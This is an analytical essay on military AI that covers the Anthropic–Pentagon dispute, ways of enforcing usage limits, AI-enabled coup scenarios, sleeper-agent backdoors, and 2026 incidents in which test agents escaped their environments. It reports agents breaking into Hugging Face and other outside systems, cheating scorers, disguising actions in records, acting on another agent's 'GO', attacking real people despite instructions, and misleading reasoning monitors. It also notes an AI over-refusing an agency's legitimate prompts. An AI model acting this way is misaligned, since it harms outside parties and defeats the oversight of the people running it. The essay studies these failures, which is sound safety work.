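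The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

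Until then the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. The designation is narrower than Hegseth first announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the San Francisco court that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system. Winning both cases would not bring back Anthropic's military business, since Lin agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers.

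### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Anthropic's directors, so a company that can forbid a lawful operation has some control over military policy that nobody elected it to have. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made this argument in the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. It added that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

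There is also the practical worry that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company to decide whether a clause applies. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. But even an offer of exceptions would alarm an officer who might have to make that call during a missile attack.

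*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a less drastic solution than a blacklist, in which the state owns the software that routes tasks, keeps logs and approves actions, and treats commercial models as replaceable parts. A supplier could then refuse some uses, and the armed forces could give those tasks to another model. The proposal is untested, and switching models takes work, because each model makes different mistakes. But the Pentagon is already moving to several suppliers, which weakens its claim that one company's limits endangered national security.

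Anthropic's case starts from the premise that a lawful use of AI can still be unwise. Surveillance law developed when agencies had too few people to read everything they could collect. AI removes this practical limit without changing the law. The government also interprets the law itself, often in secret, and years may pass before a court disagrees. "All lawful uses" can therefore mean any use that the department's own lawyers approve.

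Anthropic also argues that it knows how its models fail. Axios gives the example of an autonomous weapon that could shoot down a swarm of drones almost instantly but would have a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. A developer that has studied its model's mistakes may be able to judge this risk better than a buyer who has seen only successful demonstrations.

The argument about reliability is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. The Pentagon could test reliability by measuring how often Claude picks the wrong target, and a better model might pass. Surveillance would worry Anthropic even if Claude made no mistakes, since an accurate profile of every protester is arguably worse than a poor one. Whether to allow such surveillance is a political judgement that Congress is better placed to make than the parties to a contract. But Congress has left the question of purchased data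 open for years. Until it acts, a supplier is as free to refuse this work as any company is to turn down a contract.

In an early analysis, Lawfare accepted that Claude posed real problems of vendor reliability for the Pentagon but thought the designation went beyond what the statute authorised. The Pentagon could have protected itself by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

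### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI says it kept limits much like Anthropic's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) lists three: bans on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated systems that track behaviour. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic.

The wording may explain this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the limit on weapons as "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg notes that this is close to existing Pentagon policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. A commander who activates such a weapon could be responsible for what it does without choosing any of its targets. The Pentagon had offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's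 own wording. But a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic thought these terms would let the department set the limits aside when it considered this necessary.

In early March, after criticism of its deal, OpenAI said the two sides had added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The search of protesters' phones would breach this wording. But because the ban covers only deliberate tracking, an agency could say it was studying foreign visitors and had included Americans' phones by accident.

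xAI asked for less. A source told Axios in February that it had accepted all lawful use at any level of classification. Google's contract is not public, but the company reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A limit that the customer can turn down is closer to a default setting than to a restriction. Hegseth's order of January covers every AI contract, so the other companies that the Pentagon listed for its classified networks in May 2026 probably accepted "any lawful use" or something similar.

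The analyst's search could therefore breach one supplier's contract and be acceptable to another. A department with several suppliers can send each task to whichever model has the loosest terms. Having several suppliers improves reliability, but one company's refusal then protects the public only if the others refuse too.

### Enforcing a limit on a classified network

A contract limit does not stop anyone from typing a forbidden request. A supplier that wants more than a promise has four main tools:

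- Training can make the model itself refuse. The refusal goes wherever the model goes, but it is often crude, because the model cannot check who is asking or why. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this.
- Filters are separate programs that read the prompts and answers and can block them. They are easier to update than the model, but whoever runs the filter can usually switch it off.
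- Hosting the model itself lets a supplier cut off a customer. OpenAI's cloud-only rule also keeps its models off the computers inside drones. As Bloomberg notes, a cloud system could still make automated decisions and send them to a weapon.
- Employees with security clearances can learn what a project is for, which no filter can do reliably. But secrecy rules would normally stop them from discussing a troubling classified project with colleagues who lack clearance, possibly including their own chief executive.

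None of these would easily catch the search of protesters' phones. The analyst could ask the model to match phones to home addresses, then ask it in a separate session to rank the addresses by how often their residents travelled to the city centre, and neither request would mention a protest. An integrator's software could also combine the results without using the model. A filter that covered whole projects might detect the pattern, but it would have to store a lot of classified information about users' activity. The department has good security reasons not to let a company keep that information.

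One source told Axios that Anthropic had enough visibility to be confident users were following its policies, but another doubted this. The facts in the San Francisco case support the second source. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits. It might hear about a breach from a contractor or a journalist.

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, while OpenAI says that it runs and updates the safeguards around its own model. If the Pentagon was mainly worried about a supplier interfering with its operations, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. Perhaps it trusted OpenAI more, or perhaps it cared less about technical control than about a company publicly refusing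 it.

### Could military AI help a few people seize power?

The dispute over surveillance concerns a government that uses AI too freely. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider something worse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. The part of their argument that concerns armed forces can be set out as five premises:

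1. Seizing power by force has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse.
2. AI will become able to do the work of soldiers and officials.
3. Governments will give AI enough of this work that human refusals no longer matter.
4. A few people could make the AI systems obey them, either openly or through a loyalty secretly built into them.
5. Courts, legislatures and other armed groups would not stop these people in time.

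Recent history offers some evidence that human refusal matters. South Korea's president declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers hesitated, and within hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end it. The country's Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who resisted and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police. Machines that carried out every order might have cleared the building before the vote.

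Soldiers often obey terrible orders. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government sent him to prison, and the army attacked without him. Human refusal is an unreliable protection, so losing it would matter less in some countries than in others. Refusal probably matters most in democracies, where soldiers are more likely to see a coup as a crime.

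The premise about ability is a forecast, since no army has robots that could occupy a parliament and hold it against a crowd. Drones can kill the lawmakers inside, but that would not by itself get civil servants, police and banks to accept a new government. However, a coup would not require automating every soldier. AI could help a small loyal force find its opponents, read their messages and coordinate its own movements much sooner than it could replace the infantry.

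Armed forces may also automate more slowly than the third premise requires. Officers are reluctant to make themselves unnecessary, and machines still need people to arm, fuel and repair them, who can refuse too. But unlike a soldier outside the parliament, who can see what is happening, a mechanic prepares a drone before anyone has given the criminal order and may learn of it from the news. Competition with other countries could also push an army to automate faster than its officers would like.

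A military AI system could be dangerous through either open or secret loyalty. A system openly built to obey the chain of command will obey the president at the top of it, even if the president is breaking the law. For a system to have a secret loyalty, someone would have to plant it during development and hide it from testers. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that something like this is technically possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

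Getting military AI systems to change sides would be much harder than getting a model to insert flaws in a laboratory test. The plotters would have to hide the secret loyalty from colleagues and outside testers and make it survive several rounds of retraining, and the trigger would have to work in a situation nobody could rehearse. Open loyalty therefore seems the more realistic danger for armed forces, because it needs only a system that obeys orders and an official willing to abuse that obedience.

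The last premise is the hardest to assess. In the US, states have their own police and National Guard units, though the president can take command of the Guard. Judges can rule an order illegal, and millions of people can refuse to work. These protections take days or weeks to work, while AI systems could act in minutes. But many coups that succeed at first collapse once the plotters have to govern. Davidson and colleagues would reply that AI could also do much of the governing.

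The argument gives a good reason to put protections in place before armed forces automate more of their work, because the people who control the machines might block those protections later. It does not show that a coup of this kind is likely, since all five premises must hold and at least two concern technology that does not yet exist.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems refuse to help with coups and that independent auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. They also propose that developers share powerful capabilities with more than one group, so that no small group has exclusive access, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

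Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage from a secret loyalty in one company's model. It would do very little about open loyalty, because all the models would answer to the same commander. Audits would also help little, because an openly obedient system has no hidden behaviour to find. To deal with open loyalty, the systems would have to refuse some orders, or someone outside the chain of command would have to approve those orders.

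A built-in refusal to help with a coup seems compatible with "all lawful uses", because a coup is illegal. But the model would have to recognise a coup, and the people giving the orders would describe it as something else, such as protecting parliament from terrorists. If a supplier added the refusal on its own initiative, it might also count as a supply-chain risk, because the D.C. Circuit ruled that a restriction can be one even when the motives behind it are good. The government could avoid this problem by writing the refusal into its own requirements. The limit would then come from elected officials, which would also answer the Pentagon's objection to limits set by companies.

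The refusal would need careful limits. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to escort nine Black students into a school whose integration the state's governor opposed. A machine trained never to act against a state government might have refused this lawful order. If armed AI systems could be used inside the country only with a judge's approval, a judge could still allow deployments like this one. The requirement would also delay the response to a real emergency, and a president might challenge it as an interference with the power to command.

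## Systems that act outside their operators' control

A military system can do something that nobody ordered. People use the word "escape" for three very different events of this kind: malicious code spreads past its target, a weapon malfunctions or strays, or an AI agent gets into computers that its operators never meant it to touch.

A system can act outside its operators' control without having aims of its own. A computer worm copies itself between machines because its programmers wrote it to do so. A missile follows its guidance, and an AI agent may break into the wrong network while trying to finish its assigned task. Acting outside operators' control is therefore poor evidence of independent aims. Stronger evidence would be an agent pursuing the same goal across unrelated tasks, abandoning its assigned task for that goal, or continuing after the task had ended. Investigators would also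 have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a badly written instruction or a habit that training had rewarded.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm that contained no AI, sabotaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most experts think the US and Israel built it, though neither has admitted this.

Stuxnet's developers tried to limit both its damage and its spread. It could infect almost any Windows computer, but it interfered only with certain Siemens controllers, and only if these ran motors at speeds typical of centrifuges. It then changed the motors' speed while the plant's staff saw normal readings. A copy on a USB stick would infect no more than three computers, and every copy would stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

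By the end of September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The oil company Chevron later said it had found the worm on its network. Each infected USB stick could pass the worm to only three computers, but this did not limit the total number of infections. Starting from one computer, if every infected computer passed the worm to one new stick and every stick passed it to three more computers, the tenth round alone would add 59,049 infections. Stuxnet also spread over local networks, where the limit did not apply.

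The Stuxnet worm appears to have spread from companies outside Natanz, although officials told *The New York Times* that a programming error had let it out of the plant on an engineer's laptop. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. Kaspersky later identified them as companies, including suppliers of industrial control systems. The attackers probably infected the suppliers so that someone would unknowingly carry the worm into Natanz, which had no internet connection. A worm that crosses an air gap in this way has to spread fairly freely, so its developers may have accepted that it would reach other computers and lost control only of how far it spread.

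Stuxnet's limits on damage worked much better than its limits on spread. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant it targeted, but there is no well-documented case of it sabotaging any other. Tens of thousands of owners still had to remove it from their computers.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky and alerts its operators to threats. It had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

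A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found several causes. Patriot's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's full communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so its operators had less help from other units. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them well for false alarms.

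Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for defence against a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control.

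Nobody wanted Patriot to hit the Tornado, so this was an escape from control in the same sense as an autonomous weapon hitting a bus it has classified as a tank. The case is borderline because the operators approved the launch, but their approval added very little protection, since they had hardly any information except the system's own classification. People who supervise AI agents can be in the same position if they learn about a target only from the agent's report.

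### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best evidence about AI agents comes from developers' tests of how well a model can attack computers. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a very hard test called ExploitGym on several models, including a research model it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but it let them fetch software from an internal server that had internet access. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this server, got online through it and used it to leave messages for one another.

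OpenAI gave two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, six days on its premises to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later said that its agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

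The agents gained nothing from this. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Many agents quickly worked out how to produce the right flag by cheating. They kept going because they thought the scoring program would check how they had got it, but OpenAI's version did not. The Decoder describes the goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for ways to fool the scorer. The second account seems more reliable, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

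OpenAI missed several chances to stop the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity brought down the internal server in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were online again. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI already had a program that monitored models' written reasoning, but was not running it on this test. The company says the program's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

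Of all the agents in the 2026 incidents, these came closest to showing aims of their own. Some ran experiments that helped the group but were likely to make them fail their own tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised actions in the record, although only as small trials. But the agents were still working together to pass the test, and they said they tampered with records to fool an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI had also trained some models to collaborate, and had unintentionally rewarded some cheating during training. These facts seem enough to explain the agents' behaviour. Evidence of independent aims would have been much stronger if the agents had used their new access for something unrelated to the test, but OpenAI's account does not describe any agent doing so.

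### Open connections at Irregular and AISI

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, all on simulated networks built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the networks were connected to the internet. Claude could therefore reach it without breaking out of the test environment.

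Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, including one at a security company, and Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

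In August Anthropic found runs it had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to its later assessment. Each of the four incidents involved one agent working alone, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, but that rate is a poor measure of how Claude behaves when it can reach the internet, because most of the runs presumably had no open connection. In those runs, Claude had no opportunity to attack anyone outside the exercise.

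In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that rate. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs (3%).

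In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI points out that no agent broke out of its secure test environment. The agents still escaped control, because they acted against people who had no part in the exercise. But AISI had not explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible unless the agent went out of bounds. The mistake cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

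AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the unsanctioned activity had lasted about three days. OpenAI took longer to detect its agents, and Anthropic took months. Neither of the two companies Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed Claude's attack.

### How the models reacted to signs that a target was real

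All these agents came across evidence that they had left the exercise. Their written reasoning shows what they made of it.

| Model | Whose test | What it wrote about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | The company was real but probably part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | An attack would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Continued |
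| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic | The internet was a replica; later, that the target was real | Stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | AISI | The maintainers were part of the exercise | Continued |
| OpenAI's research model | OpenAI | Hugging Face was an outside company and probably out of bounds | Mostly continued, though some agents refused |

At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in. One agent hesitated because it had no authorisation to harm real systems. Another then posted "GO" on the board, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation.

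Anthropic first thought that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation after its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and varied the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, because it carried on in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorised.

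*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment at AISI. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, usually answered that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

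Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which more often wrote that someone might be testing it. It may be more careful than the others, or just better at recognising a test. The maintainer was simulated, so models that wrote that they might be in a test were right. That makes the results hard to apply to real operations, although Mythos 5 had made the same claim in July about a real person.

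An agent's answers to direct questions are a poor guide to how it will behave during a long task. An officer might ask an agent whether a hospital's network is off limits, get the right answer, and still have little idea what the agent will do after 20 hours of failing to get into a neighbouring enemy network. Reading the agent's reasoning would help only some of the time. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

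### Why military cyber work carries the same risks

The agents in all these tests had orders to attack something. In ordinary use, an agent that breaks into a computer is clearly doing something wrong. Breaking into computers is the purpose of an offensive military agent, so only the choice of target separates a lawful operation from an escape. Some targets may also have no way in, like the unsolved tasks in OpenAI's test. An agent that cannot get into an enemy headquarters might try to break into the company that repairs its computers, much as Stuxnet's creators seem to have reached Natanz through its suppliers.

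All three organisations had also switched off safeguards that block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. OpenAI found that running its agents with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. But an armed force carrying out an offensive operation would need a filter that checked the target, because an ordinary one would block the lawful attack too.

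The use of contractors is a weaker common factor, because they built the ranges only in Anthropic's case. It is still relevant because armed forces also rely on contractors to build ranges. In 2022 the US company Cole Engineering Services won a contract worth up to $957 million that covers the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, on which American military hackers practise. The PLA has advertised for cyber ranges that work with DeepSeek. Each side of such a contract could easily assume that the other had closed the range's connection to the internet.

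An agent in an exercise has good reason to stop if it discovers that a target is real. That warning sign is absent in a military operation, where every target is real, so the agent has to judge whether it has authority to attack. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation is encouraging. However, one agent took another agent's "GO" as permission, which is a bad sign for any army that plans to use agents in teams.

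Armed forces have some protections that these tests lacked, including trained operators who watch an operation, lawyers who review it and orders that name the targets. Clear orders would probably have prevented some of the incidents, since Anthropic's instructions never said which systems were in bounds. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to, and the Patriot crews had supervision too. An army would also be unlikely to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did, but Anthropic's incidents needed only one agent, working for 10 to 34 hours.

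In Anthropic's simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Even 30% would be far too high for a weapon. Armed forces may also be slow to benefit from improvements, because they have to test each new model before using it on classified networks.

### AI agents for offensive operations

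Most public information about AI for offensive cyber operations comes from the companies that sell it. The best-known is the American startup Twenty. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reports that Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million in the summer of 2025. The company wants to use AI to help military hackers automate and speed up break-ins. *Forbes* reported that one of Twenty's job advertisements mentioned software for managing teams of AI agents.

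Twenty's chief executive, Joseph Lin, says the company exists to "industrialize cyber warfare", according to The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn*. Its investors include In-Q-Tel, a fund with links to the CIA. Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026) reports that it had raised $138 million and was valued at $1 billion by June 2026. Lin confirmed that it had contracts with the US military and intelligence agencies but would not describe them. The valuation shows that investors expect the business to grow, but it is not evidence of how well the tools work. The known contracts are worth about a sixteenth of the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's July 2025 awards to frontier AI developers.

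US Cyber Command, which runs the Pentagon's cyber operations, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is trying out commercial models and building systems that let operators switch between them. The command's first AI officer is responsible for bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations, and is open even to models from outside the US. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a plan by the Army's cyber command that leads to "semi-autonomous digital agents" by 2033, though the plan mostly covers defence and analysis.

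None of this shows how much the software decides for itself. A company could apply "AI-enabled" to a program that drafts deceptive emails for a human hacker to send, or to an agent that finds its own way through an enemy's network. The agent is much more likely to escape control, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover cyber tools.

No armed force seems to have publicly reported an AI agent breaking into systems outside its orders. The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Anthropic had complete transcripts and a strong reason to search them, yet its first review missed an incident that was six months old. An armed force would have security reasons to keep such an incident secret, and contractors who have to report one would normally tell the government, not the public. A foreign victim that found the intrusion would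 probably assume human hackers had ordered it. Military agents may also be too few, or too limited, to have caused an incident yet.

### Do isolated networks prevent escape?

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the ranges had been isolated as it intended. This is almost certainly right, because an agent on a network with no outside connection cannot attack a company on the internet. It is harder to know whether a network that its owners call isolated actually has no outside connection.

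The Irregular ranges were supposed to be isolated but weren't, and neither company had checked them properly. OpenAI's test environment had real barriers, but it also had a server that both the agents and the internet could reach. Most isolated networks need something like this, because staff have to bring in software updates and new data.

A full air gap is stronger because there is no cable for an agent to use, but people still carry devices across it. Stuxnet got into Natanz this way. In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB stick into a laptop attached to US Central Command, and code from a foreign intelligence agency spread undetected through unclassified and classified systems. The Pentagon spent nearly 14 months removing it.

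In both cases people had built the code to get in, whereas an agent on a classified network would have to get something out. It could not plug in a USB stick itself, so it would need a person to carry a file out, knowingly or not. Stuxnet was about 500 kilobytes, far smaller than a frontier model's weights, and an agent could do harm outside by writing a program of that size, without copying itself. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to persuade strangers to run malicious files, so an agent might also try this on a colleague who trusted it. There seems to be no public test of whether an agent could get anything across an air gap in this way.

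Isolating a network also does not protect the computers inside it from an agent already running there. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A classified network may link many machines, some of which hold war plans or control equipment, and the model's developer often cannot see what its agents are doing there.

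Armed forces can isolate agents during testing, training and office work, but not during an offensive operation, because the agent has to reach the enemy's systems. The best substitute for isolation is probably a separate system that the agent cannot change and that blocks all traffic except to approved addresses. Such a system could have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face if it had also covered the internal server. It would help less if an enemy headquarters and a hospital shared a server, because the server's address would be on the approved list.

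## Are military programmes riskier than commercial ones?

An agent that attacks enemy computers is harder to contain than an office chatbot, but armed forces use both. The case for thinking that military AI as a whole is riskier than commercial AI has four premises:

1. Secrecy keeps outsiders from reviewing military programmes.
2. Competition between countries rewards speed over testing.
3. Military tasks call for dangerous capabilities with fewer safeguards.
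4. Long chains of contractors blur responsibility.

The conclusion is that military programmes are more likely than commercial ones to produce leaks, misuse or escape from control. It could be false even if all four premises are true, because armed forces have protections that most companies lack, such as security clearances. It also concerns only how often things go wrong, not how much harm results.

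### Secrecy

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The Pentagon promised that existing programmes would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The office's new website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and its principal deputy, Andy Mapes, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Earlier versions named other officials and described the office's priorities. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's director had left the post and suggested that several other senior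 jobs were vacant.

A soldier or supplier who finds a fault in Maven needs to know who can fix it. But Vincent wrote less than two weeks after the renaming, when the office was still changing the site, so it may restore some of the information. Even with a full list of names, readers would learn little about how well the office tests its software.

Test reports would reveal more, but they have also become harder to find. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. In mid-August the watchdog group POGO found that the files were still online for anyone who had the addresses, and published its own links to them. Federal law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified report every year.

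Other basic facts have never been public. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects as of 2023. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever required the senior review in its policy on autonomous weapons. Four years later it declined to say whether this was still true. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the governance of advanced AI by April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that there was no public sign of it by the end of June, although the department was not required to announce it.

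Secrecy can also make a system safer, because an enemy who reads that a targeting system fails in fog can wait for fog. The Pentagon said it had removed the test reports for operational security, and the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported in *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* that the reason was fear that enemies could use AI to exploit them. This worry is reasonable for 25 years of reports, which a model could search for patterns much faster than a person could, but it is a weaker reason for hiding who runs Maven.

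Secret military programmes get some outside review. Congressional committees, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can examine work that the public cannot see. Commercial developers also keep much of their testing confidential, and federal auditors have no comparable general right to inspect it.

Military and commercial programmes differ more clearly in what happens after a failure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies published accounts and outsiders investigated. No armed force seems to have done anything similar after an AI agent failed. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for other armies and developers to learn from military failures, whether or not it makes those failures more common.

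### Speed

The best evidence that the Pentagon values speed over caution is an AI strategy Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, in which he told his department that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and in a large bureaucracy it can also mean agreement between offices.

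The Department of War's (2026) strategy turned this ranking into rules. The department must be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and must treat this as a main criterion when choosing suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing, contracting and hiring among the possible "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, in a speech about such barriers, "we are blowing up these barriers." Officials must measure how quickly they deploy AI and how much people use it, but the strategy contains no similar requirement to count errors or accidents.

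The board cannot waive laws. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the strategy with a defence law for 2026, in which Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of better security. They suspect that the Pentagon will favour speed and that Congress will have to press it to take those benefits seriously.

Hegseth had already cut the test office. He said in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum dated 27 May, that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

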